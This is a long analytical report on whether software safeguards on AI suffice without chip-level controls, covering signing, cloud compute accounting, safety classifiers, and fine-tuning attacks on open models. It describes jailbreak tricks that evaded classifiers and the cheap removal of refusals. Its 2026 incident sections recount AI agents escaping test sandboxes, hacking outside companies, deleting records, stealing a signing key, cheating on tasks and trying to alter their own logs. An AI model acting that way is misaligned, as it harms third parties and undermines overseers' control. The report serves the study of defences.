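# Hardware-based control of AI: whether software safeguards are enough without controls built into chips

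## What is to be controlled, by whom, and what a chip can add

Hardware-based control of AI is the use of features in computer chips, or in the servers that hold them, to report on or restrict how people build and run AI systems. The chips are AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic of training and running large models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. They differ from the chips in weapons. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power as a policy tool, remarked in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that the chip in a tank or a rocket is closer to the one in a washing machine.

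Policy researchers call a feature of this kind a hardware-enabled mechanism. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, warns in a primer on these mechanisms that without export controls, keeping AI out of malicious hands could require an intrusive surveillance regime that would harm the economy and democratic values. Part of the appeal of a mechanism in the chip is that it might help keep AI out of malicious hands with less surveillance of people.

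Many familiar controls on AI do not rely on chips. For example, a developer may train its model to decline certain requests, a cloud company may close an account, or a contract may forbid resale. The dispute is over whether such measures are enough or whether some controls need hardware anchoring. A hardware-anchored control depends on a secret or a circuit inside a chip, so changing the software does not remove it.

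The idea predates the current AI boom. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by a large group of academic and industry researchers, raised the possibility of security features in AI chips. In January 2024 the research institute RAND published a paper on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. The same month, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) outlined a security module for every high-performance AI chip, which would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date and any required licence was valid. That August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed a more ambitious device that could enforce changing rules, with international agreements in mind. In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to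 attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

### The layers an AI system runs on

A chatbot's answer to a question depends on several layers of software and hardware. The model consists of its weights, which Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes as billions or trillions of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts until the model scores well at its task. The weights are only a file, so application software has to load them, feed in the question and return the answer. The operating system, one layer down, divides memory and processor time among programs and controls which files and network connections each program may open. Below it is firmware, which is stored on the device, starts and runs the hardware, and can usually be updated by the manufacturer. The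 chip is the next layer, and its circuits cannot be changed after manufacture. The data centre houses all of these layers and includes the racks, cables, power supply, locks and staff.

Controls can sit at any of these layers, and each has its own way of coming off.

| Layer | A control that sits there | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training the model to decline some requests | Further training by anyone who holds the weights |
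| Application software | Filters on questions and answers, account checks, logs | Running the same weights under another program |
| Operating system | Permissions that keep a program away from files or the network | Administrator rights, or a fresh installation |
| Firmware | A licence check that arrives as an update | Substitute firmware, unless the chip rejects it |
| Chip | A key or circuit without which the chip will not run | A physical attack or a design flaw |
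| Data centre | Locks, inventories, inspections | Moving the chips, or misleading the inspector |

In the software rows, each layer starts the one above it, so whoever controls a lower layer can alter or replace whatever runs on top. Someone who controls the operating system can get around a filter in the application, and someone who can load different firmware can get around the operating system. This is the basic technical reason for moving a control to a lower layer.

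Not all of the proposals require changes to the hardware, however. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in a technical report for ARIA, a British government research agency, sort the possible changes to an AI accelerator into hardware that the designer integrates, hardware that someone retrofits, firmware and software. The abstract of *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a firmware scheme that disables a chip unless it holds an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Because the scheme arrives as an update, chips already on the market could support it within a year, provided they have certain fairly common security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up by a team that had proposed a firmware off-switch as the fastest option, warns that a sophisticated physical attack on such a switch might need to break only a single point of failure. The team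 therefore argues for building the off-switch into the chip's circuits. That is sturdier, but it does nothing for chips already sold, and a mistake in a circuit is much harder to correct than one in firmware.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, in which a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. A company could apparently comply with the bill's requirements without changing a chip, so it is worth asking which layer any proposal in this field affects.

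### Keys, signatures and the root of trust

A chip can reject software that its own owner wants to install. On many modern phones, for example, an owner can wipe the storage and copy on a home-made operating system, but the phone will then fail to start because the manufacturer has not signed that system.

Signing uses a pair of very large numbers, a private key (*sk*) that the manufacturer keeps secret and a public key (*pk*) that it can show to anybody. The two are mathematically related, but nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one. Before releasing a new version of the phone's system, the manufacturer runs the file, *m*, through a hash function, H, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint and gives a quite different fingerprint if a single character changes. The manufacturer then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce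 the digital signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), and sends it with the file. The phone accepts *m* only if Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), σ) is true. Anyone can run this check, but only the holder of *sk* can produce a signature that passes it.

If the public key sat in ordinary storage, the owner could overwrite it with a key of their own and then sign whatever they liked. So the manufacturer fixes the public key, or its fingerprint, in the processor, next to a small start-up program that nobody can rewrite. When the phone powers on, this program runs first. It checks the signature on the next piece of software and starts that piece only if the check passes. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, up to the operating system and the apps. The key in the processor is the root of trust: every later check depends on it, and none of them checks the key itself.

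A signature shows only that the holder of a particular private key approved a particular file and that nobody has altered the file since. The signed software may still contain a security hole, which won't stop it from starting up. If the private key leaks, anyone who obtains it can sign anything. The whole chain also depends on the owner being unable to get inside the processor and interfere with the first check.

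Phones are also a useful precedent because their security hardware never served only the user. *Hardware Platform Security for Mobile Devices* (2022) describes mobile platforms as having to satisfy network operators, regulators, corporate administrators and ordinary users. Regulators wanted serial numbers that a thief could not change. Operators wanted a lock that kept a subsidised phone on the network that had paid for it, which restricts the phone's own user. Similar mechanisms have since spread to other hardware. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* cites Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, which limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency so that enough of them would reach gamers. CNAS adds Google, which uses on-chip features to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and multiplayer games that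 rely on a security chip in the player's computer to stop cheating.

Those last two examples differ in who owns the machine being checked, which matters a great deal for AI. Google is checking its own machines, while the games company is checking a machine that belongs to the player who might be cheating.

### Five cases, and who owns the machine

The owner of a computer has the administrator's password and can delete any program on it, install another operating system, disconnect it from the network or sell it. With time and equipment, they can also physically open it. A control in ordinary software therefore lasts only as long as the owner wants it to. In each of the five situations where someone wants to control an AI system or the chips it runs on, the first thing to establish is who owns the hardware.

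A company that runs an AI model may want to keep it from reading certain files, sending data out or switching off its own monitoring. The company owns or rents the machine and wants the control to hold. It has to guard against a program, or an intruder coming in over the network, and neither can ordinarily open a server and attach probes to it. Software in a layer that the model cannot reach may therefore be enough. A chip can add a further barrier in case that software has a flaw, and can help protect the model's weights from theft.

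A provider is also well placed to control its customers, whether it is a cloud company renting out chips or an AI company answering questions from its own servers, because the customers never have the machine. The provider can filter and log their use and cut off their access. Heim said in the interview on compute governance that a cloud firm may see only how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, but that this is already very useful. That makes sense, because a very large training run needs a great many chips for a long time. The customer is more exposed than the provider. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that the hardware operator has privileged software access on the chip, and that cloud computing increased interest in hardware-based security for that reason. TEEs, or trusted execution environments,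 are isolated areas of a processor, also known as secure enclaves.

The problem is different when a developer wants to control copies of its model that others hold, whether through an open-weight release, a licensed installation on a client's servers or theft. In each case, the person running the model can remove the filters and retrain it until it no longer refuses any request. For a chip to help, the developer would have to encrypt the weights so that they run only on hardware that enforces the developer's terms. If anyone can download the weights and run them on any machine, adding controls to new chips does not tie the weights to those chips.

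When a government imposes controls on chip owners, it is controlling the chip itself, usually one that a company has exported under conditions. The owner may be a law-abiding data centre or a smuggler's customer, so CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. If inspectors can visit occasionally, a tamper-evident chip, which shows traces of interference, could be enough. Otherwise, the chip has to withstand interference by itself. According to CNAS, commercial security features are typically not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

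Rival states checking each other are the hardest of the five. Each state owns its machines, has laboratories capable of attacking a chip, and would have reason to distrust a mechanism the other had designed. Petrie and colleagues observe that AI is intangible and general-purpose, and so may be even harder to govern internationally than other technologies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists two open challenges among others: protecting against attackers "up to and including state-level actors" and keeping the chip owner's data and trade secrets private.

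### The two positions

Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who also co-wrote the 2024 interim report, argue for hardware controls in a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. They say it is hard to achieve sufficient security without grounding it "all the way into the hardware layer", because otherwise there are many cheap ways to tamper with security and monitoring. They also consider using software alone. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a claim about a computation without revealing the data behind it, could in theory verify some of the same things. Ammann and Dalrymple want that research to continue but call the technique's present cost for AI egregious. They propose enclosing the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second "guarantee processor" that checks and optionally restricts how the chip is used. They acknowledge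 that this does not yet exist, and call for a three-year programme of about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, arguing that industry is unlikely to build the technology unprompted.

Others go further. Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, enforced by both law and chip-level security, an approach modelled on modern phones. *Can hardware save us from software*, a LessWrong post, claims that "If you control AI hardware, you control AI." That seems too strong. A government that can stop a chip from running has leverage over whoever depends on the chip, but that power alone does not let it make a running model behave well. The post also concedes that the devices it favours are not ready for deployment.

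Heim took a more sceptical view in 2024, arguing that enthusiasm for hardware mechanisms should be tempered because software or firmware can serve many of the same purposes. He named two advantages of hardware. First, it resists tampering, because a buyer can replace all the software on a server but not the circuits in its chips. Second, a restriction built into a chip applies from the first time the chip is switched on and remains through every resale, whereas monitoring software has no effect until an owner agrees to install it. For Heim, whether either advantage justifies using hardware depends on whom the mechanism has to withstand.

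The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Heim grants that hardware resists tampering better, and Ammann and Dalrymple say only that security without it is hard to reach, not that it is impossible. They differ mostly on how often the owner of the machine is the opponent. When an operator runs its own AI or a provider serves customers, the owner wants the control to work, and Heim's point looks strong. With copies in other hands, exported chips and rival states, the owner may want to remove the control, and Ammann and Dalrymple have the stronger case, at least in principle.

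Software has some use even in those cases. Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require a class of specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which, Eastland reports, can track the location of processors for US government audits. The requirement puts much more pressure on a company that hopes to keep buying from Nvidia than on someone who acquires the chips third-hand and has signed nothing. Heim's two advantages would matter for roughly the second kind of buyer, if the chip could also withstand that buyer's attempts to open it.

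## Software safeguards on models their developer hosts

Customers of a hosted AI model send it text over the internet and receive text back, or have it do tasks with software tools the developer provides. They can try to write prompts that get around the model's refusals, but they cannot remove the filter that checks its answers because they don't control the machine it runs on.

### One request through the safeguards

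When a customer asks a hosted model for help making a nerve agent, the company's software first checks the account. It can turn away banned users and reserve riskier features for customers who have verified their identity. Someone with a false name or a borrowed account may get past this check, so it works better against casual misuse than against a determined person.

Next, an input classifier, usually a smaller AI model, scores the question for signs of a forbidden subject. If the score is too high, the main model never receives the question. This works on blunt requests but less well on requests that look innocent until the main model puts their parts together.

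The main model may then decline because its developer trained it to. Trained refusal covers far more subjects than a classifier built for one kind of danger, but some customers find wording that gets around it, called a jailbreak. Someone with the weights could also train the refusal away, but these customers don't have them. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier scores the text as it is generated and can cut it off partway.

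Many customers now want agents, which are models that can act as well as talk, for instance by running code. To act, an agent writes a request, known as a tool call, which separate software either carries out or rejects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review tool calls that need elevated permissions and either block them or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A permission check can stop a harmful action regardless of the reasoning that led to it, if someone has set the permissions correctly.

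The company also logs the exchange, which doesn't block the request but lets staff later find a pattern across many requests that each looked harmless. They can then suspend the account, and the customer loses access to the model until they manage to open another account.

### How well the classifiers work

The most complete published figures on classifiers come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 customer conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

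Attackers later found two ways around that design. They scattered a request in fragments through a harmless document, or had the model answer in code words, so that neither the question nor the answer looked dangerous alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that such tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of hard science questions, one trick cut a Claude model's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Attackers would probably find tricks that reduced accuracy less, so the team built a classifier that scores the answer together with the question.

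Running a second model over every conversation is expensive, so the final version starts with a much cheaper check called a linear probe. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. If ψ is the list of those numbers at a given word, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = S(W·ψ + b)

where training sets the values of W and b, and S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system averages scores over recent words so that a single alarming word does not set it off. About 5.5% of live traffic scored high enough to go on to a separate classifier, and for those exchanges the system combined the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

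Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a serious flaw whenever a single attack produced answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, question and answer scored separately | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
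| Question and answer scored together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal figures count every refusal, justified or not, so the last design wrongly refused at most one request in 2,000. The figure of 3.5 is a percentage of the compute the older classifiers used, not of the model's compute. If the older classifiers still added about 23.7% to the model's compute, the new ones would add less than 1%.

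The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, and at the older system's rate they would have found three or four. The new system is probably better, but a difference this small could be partly due to luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak, defined here as an attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, in 1,736 hours of attempts. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

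Anthropic ran these tests itself, with testers working for bounties and AI models grading the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits American and British government institutes with rigorous testing of the company's safeguards but gives no rates. The test figures also provide little evidence about other subjects, such as fraud or hacking, where harmful requests may be harder to separate from ordinary ones.

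A classifier also works only when it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

### Cloud firms and their customers

A cloud firm that rents out chips typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data, so it has no text to run a classifier on. It has to rely on its billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) rates these records as very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify.

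The records put a ceiling on what the customer can have done. If a customer rents N chips for t seconds, and each chip can perform at most r operations a second, the total cannot exceed

C = N × r × t

If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, a customer using 1,000 chips for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so this customer cannot have trained such a model on those chips in that time. With 10,000 chips, the maximum would be about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, and the provider would have a reason to ask the customer questions.

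The provider can try to learn what a large customer is doing through workload classification, which infers the type of job from outward signs. Training a very large model tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. Classifiers trained on records of these signs have reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures.

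The classifier may be less accurate on real customers' jobs, because the researchers generated most of the data by running jobs themselves, with more uniform software than customers use. Even a 5% error rate would overwhelm a regulator with false reports. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs of which ten needed reporting, and the classifier was wrong about 5% of the others, the provider would send in roughly 500 false reports.

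Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody has systematically tested the method's accuracy against customers who deliberately evade it, and considers the method ready only for cooperative settings. A customer could add noise to the pattern of use or split the work among several accounts or providers, much as criminals divide a large payment into smaller ones to stay under a bank's reporting limit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to these tactics as an unsolved problem.

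Identity checks would help by letting providers add up one customer's use across accounts. Very few customers need enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider could investigate each of them closely, as banks do with high-risk clients. But providers would have to coordinate, because a customer rejected by one can go to another, perhaps in another country. Ansari therefore rates these checks as near-term rather than ready. The US executive order that imposed them for foreign cloud customers lost its force in January 2025. A counter in the chip would not solve the coordination problem by itself, because someone would still have to collect the counts from different providers and match them to one customer.

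### What a switch in the chip would add

The main argument that software is enough in these two cases is that the operator already has authority over the machines. A company that controls its servers can end any job, cancel any password, disconnect any machine or cut the power. A cloud provider can do the same to its customers, and *Governing Through the Cloud* rates the suspension of accounts as highly feasible and already in wide use. Stopping one particular model while leaving the customer's other work alone is harder, because the provider cannot see which model is running. An off-switch in the chip would give the operator another way to do what it can already do, and would give new power only to somebody else, such as a government.

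Software is also easier to correct than a circuit, and Anthropic could replace its classifiers when attackers found a weakness.

I think this argument is right about authority, but it is useful only if the operator notices the problem in time and its software still obeys it. In 2026 both conditions became harder to meet.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to work without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they reached the internet anyway, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data there. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

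OpenAI gives several causes. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that supported the tests. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating, so agents went looking for answers elsewhere. The safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products were not running, nor were the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

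An internal OpenAI team saw some of this behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Its security alert came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

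An off-switch on the chip would not have changed what happened, because OpenAI could already have stopped the tests at any moment. It didn't know that it should until the alert came, and then it began to stop them. The chips would presumably have passed a licence or location check, since an authorised company was using them for its own work. A more basic problem is that the AI chips did the arithmetic that produced the agents' text, and that arithmetic looks much the same whether the text is a spreadsheet formula or an attack. The agents' actions ran elsewhere, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes.

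The software safeguards, by contrast, might have made a large difference. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI ran these checks after the breach, knowing what to look for, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the safeguards work.

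OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August, the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring on this scale uses much more computing than Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI puts it at about 20% of the computing used by the models it watches, according to a Russian news report, Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

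After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, all in hacking tests that one outside partner built. As Anthropic describes them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

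The immediate cause was a misconfiguration that left the models with internet access when they had been told they had none. The models were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic says the models themselves behaved badly too, explaining away evidence that the systems were real and accepting harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Controls built into chips would have helped even less here than at OpenAI, because the faulty connection was in the partner's test environment and the AI chips were working as their owner intended. A signed report from the partner's machines could have revealed the wrong network setting, but only if someone had recorded the correct setting and compared the two. When a partner is careless rather than dishonest, an ordinary test before each run can reveal the same error, and Anthropic now asks outside testers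 to do one.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. It also built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August the tests had resumed, but some training environments were still paused.

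OpenAI had to stop work again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted on 1 October. As in July, OpenAI was able to halt the work without any help from the chips. A barrier outside the misconfigured software might have prevented the escape, but it would have belonged in the network rather than in the chips.

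### Safeguards that share a flaw

Software safeguards can fail for the same reasons as the software they guard. Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on the records of its three main incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the hacking classifiers on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents. But a monitor that relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. The monitor made the same mistake as the model, so it did not really add a second layer of defence.

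Shared software components create the same problem at a lower level, because a flaw in one can be present in several defences at once. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI set its own agents to attack its defences. They found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool built into much of the web's software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood separately found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

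OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, and that companies should assume a model may attack the control system. Independent controls do not have to be hardware. OpenAI's new design has two separate layers of network isolation, and neither requires a new kind of AI chip. But a separate device is independent in a way that another program on the same machine cannot be, and that may be worth having for a few functions.

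Isolation is the clearest example. A network device outside the server could allow a sandbox to contact only the model, and an agent that took over the server would still not control the device. In Anthropic's incidents, such a device could have made up for the partner's mistake. But it enforces whatever rules people give it, so a wrong rule would do as much damage there as in software. It also would not have helped in a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, because the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

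Hardware could also protect signing keys. During the July incident, agents obtained a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal services. A dedicated security chip can hold a key and sign with it without releasing it. An intruder who controlled the service could still request signatures, but could not copy the key and keep using it after losing access. Secure enclaves are meant to protect a model's weights in a similar way.

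OpenAI found that some models had tried to erase or alter their own records, though none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors use. A separate machine that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones would make such attempts harder, but someone would still have to read the entries. Anthropic had the transcript of its January incident all along and found it only in August. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the earlier-reported cases. All three functions can run on network devices, security chips and servers that companies can already buy, so an operator that wants this independence does not have to wait for a new AI chip.

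## Software safeguards on models that others can copy

When a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, the account checks, classifiers and logs remain on the developer's servers. The copy has only the safeguards trained into the weights, mainly the model's tendency to refuse certain requests.

### Why a refusal comes off

A refusal is not a separate rule that sits somewhere in the file. It is a pattern in the same weights that hold everything else the model can do. Developers create it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, in this case dangerous requests paired with refusals. At each step, the training program compares the model's answers with the desired ones, computes an error L, and shifts the weights, θ, in the direction that reduces it:

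θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets how far the weights move. Anyone who has the weights can run the same procedure on examples in which the model complies with requests it was trained to refuse, and the model then refuses less and less.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than the original training did. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Someone who removes a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents therefore doesn't have to teach it any chemistry.

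*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. According to Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune. The attack also worked on Meta's Llama 2, whose weights are public. Harmless training data weakened the safeguards too, though less, so a company could damage them by accident while adapting a model to its own business.

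Newer models have not done much better. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in August 2025 that people can remove such safeguards "quickly and cheaply", and Gomes cites AISI work from that year in which removal took a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes. By July 2026, safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of recent open models' hacking skills, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, so the testers asked again a few times.

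### Training a model to resist retraining

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Some simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's training and adjust the weights so that the attack has little effect. Another group, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests so that the model produces nothing useful.

The inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that even the best withstand only several hundred when other researchers attack them. This is probably partly because inventors test a few attacks with fixed settings, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the settings until an attack works.

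Hossain and colleagues tried to imitate that persistence by running nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, five of which had added defences, and searching through 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific and convincing compliance. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that complies but has lost its knowledge isn't much help. For every model, including the five with added defences, at least one attack pushed the compliance score above 0.74.

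The models in that comparison were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the score does not measure whether the answers would work in practice. Still, the result is evidence against relying on refusals to safeguard a capable model after it is published.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A different approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched every document for terms associated with biological weapons. In the stricter version, they removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the collection. In the other version, a small AI classifier checked the documents flagged in the data for the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1%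 of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers related to the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), over ten times as much training as the circuit-breaking defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, told the University of Oxford (2025) that filtering can be "a powerful tool in helping developers balance safety and innovation".

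Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result to mean that roughly 10,000 steps of retraining would undo the filter, and estimate that this would cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Their own experiment concerned protein models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viruses and left their work on other proteins largely intact, and the effect grew with the size of the model. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then brought almost all of the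 lost ability back. The hardest case, the largest model, took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a real job achieves about a third of that, so the time on one chip is

2.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.34 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 70,000 seconds

or about 20 hours. At $4 an hour, that is roughly $80.

Bigger models may be harder to restore. The model with 3 billion parameters was 20 times larger than the one with 150 million, and restoring it took somewhere between 30 and 80 times as much computing. If that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger still might cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would deter a hobbyist but not a company or a state. This estimate extrapolates a long way from protein models, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

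Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. The weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can read it without the model's help.

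The filter's value therefore depends heavily on how hard the removed material is to find. Most viral sequences are public, but Maiwald and colleagues found that a model trained on some viral families learned little about the others, so restricting access to data on the most dangerous families could make the filter last longer. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, since programmers also need much of what an attacker needs to know.

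Leaving dangerous knowledge out of published models would do little about theft, because the model a company hosts for paying customers may well contain that knowledge, with classifiers restricting access to it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Some researchers are trying to confine a risky ability to a small part of the weights that the developer can cut out before release. The developer could then publish the reduced version and keep the full one for trusted users, but the full version would still need protection from theft.

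### How far behind the open models are

Weak safeguards matter more when open models are close behind the best hosted ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months on its combined index of benchmark results. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months.

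AISI compared open and closed models on hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months before. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did noticeably worse on the long attack. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. According to an October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the best open model is six to seven months behind on hacking, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

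The open models were also cheaper. One long attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If they do after roughly the usual lag, the classifiers and account checks around the closed models will have given defenders some months, but anyone who stole a closed model would have its abilities without that lag.

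### Gomes's case for governing the chips

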